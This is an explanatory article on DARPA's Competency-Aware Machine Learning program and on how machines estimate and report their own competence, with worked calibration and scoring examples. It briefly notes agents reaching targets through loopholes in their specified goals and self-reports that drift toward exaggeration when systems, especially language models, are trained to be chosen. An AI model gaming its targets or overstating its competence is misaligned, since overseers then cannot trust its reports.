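# Defense research on machines that assess their own competence and uncertainty

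## Competence, confidence and calibration

Competence self-assessment is a machine's own estimate of how well it can do a given task. The machine may make this estimate before, during or after the task. The estimate is meant to help a person decide which jobs to hand to the machine and when to take them back. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* describes the field as methods that "quantify and communicate" to a system's human supervisors what it can and cannot do. Starting in 2019, the US defense research agency DARPA funded a program on the subject called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML).

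At noon, a car's camera software might estimate the distance to an obstacle to within half a meter. At dusk, the contrast drops and the errors grow to several meters, but the software keeps sending estimates to the brakes in the same format and at the same rate. Nothing in the output distinguishes the good estimates from the bad ones. The driver has watched the car brake correctly all afternoon and has no reason to take over.

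Real systems come close to this. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compares vehicles with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. The equipped vehicles had a 27 percent lower rate of pedestrian crashes over all light conditions, but no advantage at night on roads without streetlights. That comparison covers only the loss of performance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating whether Tesla's camera-only driving system warns of such a loss. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, glare and airborne obscurants, not dusk, impaired the system's view, and the system either failed to detect these conditions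 or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July while the investigation was still open, adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had inhibited the system.

A *controlling condition* is a feature of the situation, such as glare or darkness, that changes how well a system performs. People are not always good at guessing which conditions matter. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) suggests that clothing designed to make pedestrians stand out to human drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems. This is one reason to have the machine identify and report its own controlling conditions. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes an attempt at the defense company BAE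 Systems to do this for a neural network that judges distances to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The intended output is a warning that darkness may lead the network to misjudge the distance to an embankment ahead. Such a warning, in words or numbers a person can understand, is a *competence statement*.

### Competence depends on a standard

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) treats competence as a relation between several things rather than a property of the machine. Its running example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it.

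The *agent* is the truck's software, including its algorithms, models, data and any approximations they rely on. The *context* is everything else that affects the job, such as the road network, the weather and the hardware. An overheating processor is therefore a change of context, and it can make competent software incompetent. The *outcomes* are the results somebody might care about, such as the delivery time or the number of damaged doughnuts. An *evaluator*, who may be a dispatcher, a city official or the agent itself, has a *competence standard* that the outcomes must meet. Israelsen and colleagues write a measure of competence as I(· | C, A, Σ), where the dot stands for the outcomes and states being compared, C is the context, A is the agent and Σ is the standard.

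The last symbol, the standard for success, affects how competent the machine is judged to be. Suppose that a truck makes 1,000 simulated runs on one map. In 900 of them it arrives within two hours without capture, and in 600 it does so within one hour. A dispatcher with a two-hour standard can expect success 90% of the time, and a dispatcher with a one-hour standard only 60%, although the software, map, gang and runs are the same. Israelsen and colleagues likewise designed their scores to fall when the minimum acceptable outcome rises and the spread of outcomes stays fixed.

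Two evaluators can therefore disagree about a truck's competence without either being wrong. A bakery owner who counts deliveries may call it competent while a city official who counts traffic tickets calls it incompetent. Nobody can say how competent a system is until somebody names the standard. The paper concedes that a person has to supply that standard, and that finding evaluators who can do so knowledgeably and without bias could be a major undertaking.

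Luck is a harder case. If the gang's motorcycles break down, a badly designed truck will arrive safely. Few people would call the truck competent for that, and it doesn't meet the definition either, as long as "outcomes" means the whole spread of results the agent would produce over many runs in that context. One success is weak evidence about that spread. An agent may also hit its targets through a loophole in the way its designers wrote them, so Israelsen and colleagues want an assessment to cover *how* an agent gets its results as well as *what* results it gets.

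The framework also helps separate useful competence statements from vague ones. "The truck can safely navigate the city streets" leaves out most of the context. A more useful statement is that the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km on a particular road network, with a 200 kg load and a top speed of 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors operate between 0 and 30 °C. A supervisor can test this statement and see when a job falls outside it.

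### Perceived and actual competence

A self-assessment is an estimate and can be wrong. Suppose the truck's software simulates the coming delivery many times, and the truck succeeds in 90% of the simulations. The simulated gang always gives chase, but the real gang has started to wait in ambush at junctions that are hard to escape, so the truck gets through only half the time. The truck's *perceived competence* is 90% and its *actual competence* is 50%. The difference of 40 percentage points is its *overconfidence*.

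The software simulated its model correctly, but the model left something out. Israelsen and colleagues compare the problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate their ability. They also point out that the data behind a machine's self-assessment come largely from the machine's own version of the task. Running more simulations would make the 90% figure more precise but not more accurate. Someone has to compare the estimates with real results, or at least with a simulator that does not share the agent's mistakes.

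The Kalman filter is a successful precedent for machines that assess their own uncertainty. This algorithm tracks a moving object, such as an aircraft, from noisy measurements, and computes how large the error in each position estimate is likely to be. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) note in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that engineers check these error figures against simulations in which they know the true position, and against real sensor data. If the filter gives a standard deviation of three meters and its errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of them should be smaller than three meters. If the filter passes, engineers can trust its error figures, at least in conditions like those of the test. Researchers hope to check machines' assessments of their competence at whole tasks in the same way.

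The term *machine self-confidence*, meaning a system's trust in its own ability to do an assigned task, comes from a 2015 conference paper by Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes. In their approach, designers coded the confidence values by hand, and a display showed them to the system's supervisor. This requires experts to assign a value in advance for every situation the machine might meet. Israelsen and Ahmed set out to compute the values automatically from quantities the software already produces while it plans, and they divide self-confidence into five indicators. The result is not always a probability of success. For example, if a truck is almost certain to arrive but with only one minute to spare, an engineer might reasonably have little confidence in it because the margin is so thin.

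### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that the statistical tradition long treated uncertainty as almost synonymous with probability. But the same probability can describe quite different situations. Suppose the truck forecasts 50% in two towns. In one, it has made thousands of deliveries, and the gang picks one of two roads each day by tossing a coin. In the other, it has never made a delivery and gives 50% only because it has no information.

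The uncertainty in the first town is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance in the task itself and more training data would not remove it. In the second town it is mostly *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and data could reduce it. For example, if a truck's true success rate is 70%, the variance of a single outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and observing more deliveries does not change it. But the standard error of an *estimate* of that rate after n deliveries is the square root of 0.21/n, which is about 14 percentage points after ten deliveries and 1.4 points after a thousand.

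The two kinds call for different responses. More practice runs will help in the second town but would only waste fuel in the first, where the supervisor has to accept the risk, change the route or relax the standard.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Suppose the first town installs sensors that report which road the gang has taken. The truck then has the result of the coin toss, and the "irreducible" uncertainty is gone. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning (2023)* traces the two terms to an old division between probability as a stable frequency and probability as a degree of belief, and argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. I find it easiest to specify which inputs the machine has before classifying its uncertainty.

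If two different distances can produce the same dark pixels in the camera's image at dusk, no number of training images will allow a model to tell them apart. The uncertainty is then aleatoric for that camera, though a radar might resolve it. If the training set held too few dusk images, the uncertainty is epistemic.

*Machine Learning* (2025), a review that contrasts the habits of physicists and machine learning researchers, says that the latter usually use "epistemic uncertainty" narrowly, to mean doubt about the values of a model's parameters after training. This definition does not cover uncertainty about what the model leaves out. For example, a model that does not include the possibility of an ambush can have very well-determined parameters and still be wrong.

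### Scoring a machine's forecasts

Comparing perceived with actual competence takes many forecasts and their results. Take ten deliveries, each with a forecast probability of success. Seven succeed.

| Forecast | Deliveries | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.40 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In symbols, P(success | forecast = p) = p for every p. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) gives the example that, of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct.

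The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, takes the gap between average forecast and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |success rateₖ − average forecastₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k and N is the total. The ten deliveries give 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.22, where zero would be perfect. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin instead of the average. For the deliveries, it is 0.40.

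Ten forecasts are far too few to conclude much. Even if the 40% forecasts were exactly right, both of those deliveries would fail 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Measuring overconfidence as the average forecast minus the success rate also hides some detail. The result here is only 4 points (74% − 70%), because forecasts that were too low partly cancel those that were too high.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half.

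AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / (successes × failures)

Seven successes and three failures make 21 success-failure pairs. The success had the higher forecast in 14 pairs, and the forecasts were tied in four. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

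Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the delivery succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The ten deliveries add up to 1.44, for a score of 0.144. Lower scores are better. The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

A second system faces the same ten deliveries and outputs 70% every time. Seven succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The system cannot help a dispatcher choose which deliveries to cancel. The first system has a much larger calibration error but a better Brier score, because its forecasts carry some information about which deliveries will fail. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the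 general point that a model can be calibrated while its expected score is far from that of the true classifier.

The second system's constant 70% forecast may be the best possible. If each delivery independently has a 70% chance of success, no forecaster can achieve a better expected score than 0.21. If seven of the routes were easy and three were hopeless, a better forecaster could have scored close to zero. The constant forecasts look identical in both situations, so finding out which one holds requires trying to build a better forecaster.

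A third system has the opposite failure. It outputs 51% before each success and 50% before each failure, so its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its Brier score is 0.243, worse than that of the constant forecast. Anyone who notices the pattern can easily repair this by replacing 51% with a high number and 50% with a low one. The system's ECE depends on the choice of bins, so a reported calibration error means little without them. With ten equal bins, both values land in the same bin and the error is 0.19, while with a separate bin for each value it is 0.49.

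### A good forecaster can be bad at the job

All of these scores measure the quality of the forecasts. As Israelsen and colleagues put it, the Brier score "says nothing about whether the agent performs the task well." Suppose a gang catches a truck 95% of the time, and the truck always forecasts a 5% chance of success. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.0475. A second truck that succeeds 90% of the time but always forecasts 70% gets a worse score, 0.13, even though it is far more likely to arrive.

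The hopeless truck scores well partly because its results are predictable. A constant forecast equal to the true success rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A Brier score therefore needs to be reported with the success rate and the score that a constant forecast at that rate would get.

Improving a system at its task does not automatically improve its forecasts. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the neural networks of its day were poorly calibrated, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. An evaluator therefore has to measure both accuracy and calibration.

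### Explanations and proofs answer other questions

*Explainable AI* is one of two related fields that also try to make machines more trustworthy and may be confused with self-assessment. It tries to show why a system made a particular decision. For the car at dusk, an explanation might highlight the patch of the image that led the network to estimate twelve meters. That explanation can correctly describe how the network reached its estimate even if the true distance is seven meters. Israelsen and colleagues argue that many such methods implicitly assume the agent can do the task and only needs to justify its steps. Self-assessment drops that assumption and evaluates whether the decision process is good enough for the job, without necessarily explaining any single decision.

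*Formal methods* use mathematical logic to prove that a system satisfies a specification. In settings without chance, they can give a definite yes or no, whereas a calibrated forecast gives only a probability. An engineer might prove that a car always stops in time if its distance estimates are accurate to within one meter. If the estimates become less accurate than that at dusk, the car can crash even though the proof is still valid. A self-assessment would estimate how often the car meets the one-meter condition in the current light. Israelsen and colleagues add that formal methods are hard for typical users to understand and scale badly to complex tasks that involve a lot of chance, where engineers often settle for probabilistic guarantees. They regard the two approaches as complementary, and acknowledge that their own offers no formal guarantees and that an agent can at best detect the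 problems its designers built it to look for.

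## What DARPA asked competency-aware machines to do

When DARPA announced CAML on January 31, 2019, it complained that autonomous systems gave people no feedback when a change in weather or lighting made them perform worse. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the program's manager, Jiangying Zhou, said such feedback should help people decide when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it, and which machine or combination of machines to use. A Nextgov news report on the program, *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb*, gives the example of a dog classifier that works flawlessly in daylight but mistakes a golden retriever for a black Labrador in cloudy weather.

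The formal call for proposals followed on February 19. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, DARPA did not want handcrafted solutions for particular applications, and developing new learning platforms was outside the program's scope. Teams had to add self-assessment to existing learning systems, using methods that would carry over to others. This ruled out the approach of Hutchins and colleagues, in which designers assigned confidence values by hand.

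### Two cars on a rainy night

Zhou illustrated the program with the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car reports that in these conditions it can tell a person from an inanimate object with 90% accuracy, and that it has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. DARPA concludes that the rider can now make an informed decision, but does not say which car is better.

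The obvious worry about the second car is that its 99% might be luck. A 95% confidence interval shows how much luck could matter. It is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 100%. For 99 correct answers out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 101%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

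(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96.

| Car | Record, in round numbers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 900 correct out of 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Second | 99 correct out of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% |

The second car's interval is wider, but all of it lies above the first car's. This would still be true with fewer attempts. With fewer than 100, a car's accuracy rounds to 99% only if it made exactly one mistake in at least 67 attempts, and 66 correct out of 67 still gives a lower limit of 92.0%. So if all the attempts were made in conditions like tonight's, the rider should take the second car despite its short record.

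But tonight's rain may be different. Suppose the second car built its whole record in drizzle, and tonight trucks are throwing up heavy spray, in which the car is right only half the time. If a fifth of tonight's encounters happen in spray, its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50% = 89.2%, slightly worse than the first car's 90% if the first car's record already includes that much spray. The second car's interval is still 94.6% to 99.8%, because the formula uses only the past accuracy and the number of attempts.

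The first car's long record is valuable because it is more likely to include attempts made in spray. If one attempt in 100 happens in spray, 100 independent attempts will include none in spray 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For 1,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.004%. But the attempts have to be spread over many nights, because a car can pass 1,000 pedestrians in a single evening, and its record would then cover only that evening's rain.

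The two reports also omit what kinds of mistakes the cars made. The first car's 100 errors might all be trash cans mistaken for people, which would cause some needless braking, while the second car's one error might be a person mistaken for a trash can. A rider whose competence standard is "do not hit anyone" needs a separate rate for each kind of error, and some indication of how tonight's rain compares with the rain in the record.

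### Four technical areas

To make that comparison, a machine needs a record of the conditions it has met. DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* sets out the solicitation's four technical areas, the first of which was building this record. DARPA wanted it to include both conditions that people specified before training, such as the time of day or the amount of rain, and conditions that the system discovered by working out what its behavior depended on. The second car might discover spray from other vehicles this way, since people had thought to record rain but not spray.

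The second area was *task strategies*, the recurring patterns in how a system carries out its task. DARPA's example for a self-driving car was the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes a simulated agent that learned to keep well clear of obstacles on slippery surfaces and to take the shortest path on normal ones.

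Knowing a machine's strategies as well as its success rate helps a supervisor predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that two trucks have each completed 90% of their deliveries, and that one slows down on dirt while the other drives at the same speed everywhere. If the next route is mostly dirt, the supervisor can expect the first truck to be late and the second to be more likely to skid. Strategies may also affect trust. In *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems* (2021), Allen, who led the BAE Systems team in CAML, expects people to have less confidence in a machine with high expected performance if its strategy is random.

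The first two areas depend on each other. A memory cannot store every detail of every run, so the system has to identify which conditions matter, partly by analyzing its strategies. But it can only connect a strategy with a condition if it has some record of that condition. DARPA told proposers to explain how their designs would handle this interaction.

In the third area, teams were to combine the memory and the strategies into a competence statement, a description of how the machine would do a task and how well. For a delivery truck, the statement might be that on dirt roads at night it drives slowly and arrives within an hour about 70% of the time, based on 40 earlier runs. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that work on all three areas would take up the program's first three years and end with a demonstration on a platform each team chose.

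The fourth area was demonstrations on military platforms, which would fill the final year. *DARPA trying to make autonomous systems more trustworthy* (Miller, 2019) lists some candidates, including autonomous ground resupply vehicles, surveillance drones and mission planning systems. In one possible test, vehicles would follow a leader while monitoring the environment for changes that mattered, so they would have to keep reassessing their competence during the task. In another, a person would ask several image recognition systems which of them was best at identifying, say, trucks. The systems would make this assessment once, before the task started.

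### Scoring the statement, not the listener

In a call carried by Intelligence Community News, DARPA said it planned to evaluate "the accuracy of the machine's communication of its competency", not how people perceived that competency. Suppose a car is 60% accurate in fog. A report of 60% would score well even if the driver misread the display and sped up, while a report of 95% would score badly even if the driver believed it.

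Scoring the accuracy of a machine's statements lets engineers use test logs instead of recruiting human subjects, and a team cannot raise its score by designing a more persuasive display. It also avoids treating trust as good in itself, since an accurate report about a bad machine should lower people's trust in it. But DARPA's stated purpose was better teamwork between people and machines, and a team could score perfectly without anyone showing that its reports improved human decisions.

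Israelsen and colleagues list four measures for CAML: coverage, correctness, fidelity and reliability. Planer and Sierchio, of BAE Systems, use the same four names but do not always measure the same thing.

| Measure | Question in Israelsen and colleagues | Version in Planer and Sierchio |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment capture every influence on competence? | How well the system identifies controlling conditions |
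| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each influence right? | How often it predicts the machine's strategy correctly |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competence accurately? | How often performance falls within the expected band |
| Reliability | Does the machine keep to its stated level? | How often the machine meets the operator's requirements |

Suppose darkness, rain, glare and dirt on the lens are the four conditions that affect a car's camera software. If the self-assessment includes the first three but not the dirt, its *coverage* is 75%. Calculating coverage requires knowing every condition that affects the software, which is feasible in a simulator, where engineers create the conditions, but much harder on a real road. Used alone, coverage is also easy to inflate, because a system that lists every condition it can measure will miss very few that matter.

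*Correctness*, as Israelsen and colleagues define it, discourages such padding because the system also has to get the effect of each condition right. If the car correctly reports that darkness and rain increase its errors but wrongly reports that glare makes no difference, it has two of three effects right. Planer and Sierchio instead count how often their software correctly predicts which strategy the machine will use. They report 90% correctness when the software had to name a single strategy, and 100% when it had to estimate how likely each strategy was. The second version allows for the machine's natural variability, so the two percentages measure different things.

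*Fidelity* is the closest of the four to calibration. If the car predicts 90% accuracy in darkness and achieves 88%, but predicts 80% in rain and achieves 60%, the first prediction was good and the second was badly overconfident. Planer and Sierchio measure fidelity with the Brier score but report it as a percentage where higher is better, and they don't give the conversion.

The two definitions of *reliability* measure different things. Israelsen and colleagues ask whether a machine performs at the level it states, while Planer and Sierchio ask whether it performs at the level its operator requires. The truck described earlier, which forecasts a 5% chance of success and arrives 5% of the time, is reliable by the first definition. It is unreliable by the second because almost any operator would require more than 5%.

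According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA asked the teams to specify the measures. If other teams' definitions differed as much as these two, a higher coverage score would not show that one team had built a better system than another. The measures were also meant for machines that did not use their own competence reports to improve their performance. This restriction makes the forecasts easier to check. Without it, if a car predicted a collision and braked in time to avoid it, an accurate warning would look like a false alarm.

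### Contracts, results and the public record

DARPA awarded the four main contracts between September 25 and October 10, 2019. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists $6 million for Raytheon BBN Technologies, $5.4 million for Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, $4.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for SRI International. The reported total is $20.9 million, which presumably differs slightly from the sum of these amounts because of rounding. The program was modest by DARPA's standards, since Nextgov put the agency's planned AI investment at $2 billion over five years and these contracts would be about 1% of that.

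The $20.9 million is not the cost of the whole CAML program, because other groups also worked on it. Charles River Analytics led a project called ALPACA under a separate DARPA contract. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* announced research on how robots could model the competence of their own perception software. Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* records a $135,030 grant that ran from January 2021 to November 2022.

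The budget documents do not show how much CAML cost. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the agency's request for basic research funds, has no line named CAML among its mathematics and computer science programs. The nearest match is "Foundational Artificial Intelligence (AI) Science", a new item for fiscal year 2020, for which DARPA requested $16.5 million. One of its aims was a framework for quantifying the expected performance and limits of AI systems. This closely resembles CAML, but the item also covered physics-based learning and automated chemistry, and it does not give a specific sum for CAML. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists CAML among several DARPA efforts to make learning systems more dependable, including one on situations a system has never encountered and another on deliberate deception.

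Public sources document DARPA's aims well, the work of individual teams fairly well, and the achievements of the program as a whole poorly. DARPA's *CAML*, the official program page, describes the aims and marks the program as complete, but lists no results, final report, end date or military user. The program was originally due to end in late 2023, four years after the contracts, but the page does not confirm this or mention whether the year of demonstrations on military platforms took place.

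Evidence that the work reached military users is thin. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reported that BAE Systems had delivered a first software release, which could detect environments it had not been trained for. Allen wrote in 2021 that this software *could* be integrated into image analysts' tools, including one owned by the government. In 2022, Planer and Sierchio described an extension to drone swarms as continuing research. *CAML* (2023) is a short synopsis of the program from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, and names Lael Rudd as the program's leader by then. The office was evidently following CAML, but its synopsis is weak evidence that any unit was using the results.

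Without a common set of final scores, the evidence for competence-aware machines has to come from individual teams' publications and from research outside the program.

### The case in four premises

Allen illustrates the benefit with an analyst and a machine searching 1,000 images for aircraft. Of these, 100 are unlike anything the machine trained on, and it is expected to perform poorly on another 10. The software flags these 110 for the analyst, and the machine handles the other 890. The analyst has far less to do and can still spot-check the machine's share.

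This example is hypothetical, and it works only if four things are true. Each faces a serious objection.

1. Failures are predictable from something the machine can observe. However, some failures have causes that leave no trace in the machine's sensors or records until it is too late, such as an ambush around a blind corner.
2. The predictions hold in new conditions. The trouble is that the predictor usually learns from the same limited experience as the machine it assesses, so both may fail in the same unfamiliar places.
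3. The machine reports its predictions truthfully. But if people choose machines on the basis of these reports, developers who train machines to be chosen may end up rewarding exaggeration.
4. Someone acts on the report well. Yet a person may get an accurate warning too late to use it, or may ignore it after too many false alarms.

The argument doesn't require any of the four premises to hold every time, but moderate weaknesses compound because each premise depends on the ones before it. Of 100 failures that a warning could in principle prevent, the system prevents about 66 if each premise holds for 90% of the cases that got past the one before (0.9⁴). If people act well on only half the warnings, the number falls to 36, even though the machine's predictions and reports are just as good. Preventing 36 failures may still be well worth the money, depending on how many false alarms come with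 them.

CAML's measures of coverage, correctness and fidelity all provide evidence about the first premise, but they provide evidence about the second only if the test conditions are new to the self-assessment software as well as to the machine. In Allen's example, suppose the software classifies 20 of the 100 unfamiliar images as familiar. Those images would go into the machine's pile without a flag, and a test that used only familiar images would not reveal the problem.

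The third premise was less of a problem for CAML because, in a system like BAE's, separate software computes the competence statement from measurements of the machine, and training the machine to do its task does not reward it for sounding competent. The statement can still exaggerate without any intent to deceive, for example when an agent looks competent only because it has found a loophole in its targets. The premise is more of a problem when the same training shapes both a system's work and its descriptions of that work, as in language models.

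DARPA deliberately left the fourth premise out of its scoring, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments with people. Israelsen and colleagues describe one in which 255 paid online participants approved or canceled simulated truck deliveries, with a heavy penalty for approving a run that ended in capture. Participants who saw competence reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the truck's planning software completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. Their trust in the truck rose only slightly, which the researchers take as a sign of reasonable expectations, since the delivery task was difficult. Participants made one decision per delivery, before the truck set off, whereas the driver of a car that enters fog has to notice the warning and respond to it while the car is moving.

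## Finding the conditions under which a system fails

The simplest way to find the conditions that determine whether a system succeeds is to guess a few, run the system many times and count its successes under each. Allen's 2021 dissertation begins this way, with a simulated agent that chases a moving target. Allen suspected that the target's top speed and starting distance would matter, and in 5,000 test games the agent did worse as they increased.

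Two cells in Allen's table of success rates stood out from their neighbors, but each held only five games, with two captures in one and three in the other. The 95% Wilson interval for three successes in five attempts runs from 23% to 88%, so a cell that small provides almost no evidence. Adding conditions makes the problem worse, because ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and 5,000 games would leave about five for each. The table also includes only conditions that somebody thought of.

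A better method would work out a short list of conditions from the system's own data. BAE Systems looked for these conditions in the images its network received, and SRI International in how an agent made its decisions.

### How BAE's software learns conditions

MindfuL, which BAE built with MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, is a separate program that monitors a trained neural network. ASDNews' *Mindful Technology to Provide Transparency and Build User Trust*, a BAE announcement from July 2020, gives examples of the statements BAE wanted the software to produce. In one, the machine has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, and the software recommends that a person take over. To produce this statement, the software has to recognize rain and find the results of earlier runs in rain.

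Planer and Sierchio applied MindfuL to their distance-judging network, in a task where any obstacle within eight meters required a maneuver. The team generated 80,000 images in a robot simulator, under conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. Allen describes the method in more detail, using an earlier version in which the network only had to decide whether anything was within six meters.

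The software first reduces each image to *features*, which are small local patterns such as corners, along with their rough position in the image. It then uses a *hierarchical Dirichlet process* (HDP) to group features that tend to occur together into *topics*. Researchers often use this method to sort documents. If "referee", "penalty" and "goal" often appear in the same articles, the method will tend to put them in one topic, without any prior information about football. MindfuL treats images as documents and features as words.

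An HDP also works out how many topics it needs. Statisticians explain this with a restaurant that never runs out of tables, where each new guest tends to join a busy table but sometimes starts a new one. If i − 1 guests have already sat down, nₖ of them at table k, the chances for the next guest are:

P(join table k) = nₖ / (α + i − 1)

P(start a new table) = α / (α + i − 1)

Engineers choose the number α, and larger values produce more tables. Suppose α is 1 and there are nine guests, six at one table and three at another. The tenth guest has a 60% chance of joining the larger table, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one and a 10% chance of starting a new one. The guests stand for features and the tables for topics. In the full method, how well a feature fits each topic also affects where it goes, and all images share one set of topics.

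Each image gets a short description, such as 60% topic 1, 30% topic 7 and 10% topic 9. The topics are the candidates for controlling conditions, and the software freezes them after training so that topic 7 still means the same thing when new images arrive. Allen found that these descriptions need at most 1/40,000 of the storage of the raw sensor data, which makes it practical to keep a long record of the network's experience.

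The topics are unnamed, and some are hard to interpret. In a simulated world with lava for ground, an automatic image labeler attached the word "volcano" to topic 9. Topics 1 and 15 seemed to correspond to darkness. Allen could find no common theme in topic 16, although it helped to predict how the network would process an image. A warning based on topic 16 would therefore be of little use to a driver. The team spent about four and a half hours labeling images by hand to make more of the topics understandable.

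### From conditions to strategies and predictions

MindfuL identifies a network's strategy from its *activations*, the numbers its artificial neurons output as they process an image. Allen recorded 4,096 activations per image, compressed them into two numbers and used a standard clustering method to sort the images into 11 groups. Each group counts as one strategy. Allen could interpret nine of them, including one for night images and one for red objects and walls.

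These strategies are vaguer than DARPA's rule about dirt roads. They show that the network processes night images similarly, but not what it does with them or whether it works. Allen uses activations because a map of the chasing agent's games drawn from them separated wins from losses more clearly, at least to the eye, than a map drawn from its actions alone.

The strategy a network uses can also help reveal problems. In an example from Planer and Sierchio, a network normally uses strategy 1 in darkness and used strategy 8 only in sunshine during training. If it uses strategy 8 in the dark, it is probably processing the image inappropriately.

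Two further models take an image's topics as input. One predicts the network's strategy and the other predicts its performance. The software then works out which topics raised or lowered a prediction, using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it. In a linear model, the contribution of condition j is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average:

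φⱼ = βⱼ × (xⱼ − average xⱼ)

Suppose the predicted accuracy is 95% − 30% × darkness − 10% × rain, with both conditions measured from 0 to 1. If darkness averages 0.4 and rain averages 0.2, the average prediction is 81%. For a dry, completely dark night, the prediction is 65%. Darkness contributes −30 × (1 − 0.4) = −18 points, and the lack of rain contributes −10 × (0 − 0.2) = +2 points. Together they account for the 16-point drop from the average, so the software can report darkness as the main controlling condition.

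However, Shapley values explain the predictor, not the network. If every dark training image also showed an embankment, the predictor could link errors to darkness when the embankment caused them. To tell which one caused the errors, an engineer has to change only the light. Changing one condition would be easy with the simulated agent from Charles River Analytics, because its designers could make the same slippery ground dry and see whether the agent's path changed. Allen sent a simulated robot along roughly the same path through ten versions of its world, but used the runs to check that the topics behaved consistently, not to measure how much each condition hurt performance.

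Allen's results also show how hard it can be to single out one condition. The performance predictor's most important input was the network's own estimate of whether an obstacle was present. Beyond that, the topics differed little in importance.

### What MindfuL's high scores measure

Planer and Sierchio's main results come from the second year of CAML. They report coverage above 95% and correctness of 90% for a single strategy and 100% for a spread of strategies. Fidelity was 80% with a few broad combinations of conditions and 99% with the full set of learned conditions.

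The 100% figure measures performance on an easier task than the 90% figure does. Suppose that in darkness the network uses strategy 1 for 90 images out of 100 and strategy 8 for the other ten. A predictor that always chooses strategy 1 is right 90% of the time. A predictor that forecasts a 90–10 split is exactly right about the group, but it cannot identify which ten images will trigger strategy 8. If strategy 8 leads to crashes, a driver most needs to know about those ten.

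A trained network of this kind normally produces the same activations whenever it receives the same image. The spread that Planer and Sierchio attribute to the network's "intrinsic variability" therefore presumably comes from differences between images that meet the same learned conditions, and better conditions might reduce it.

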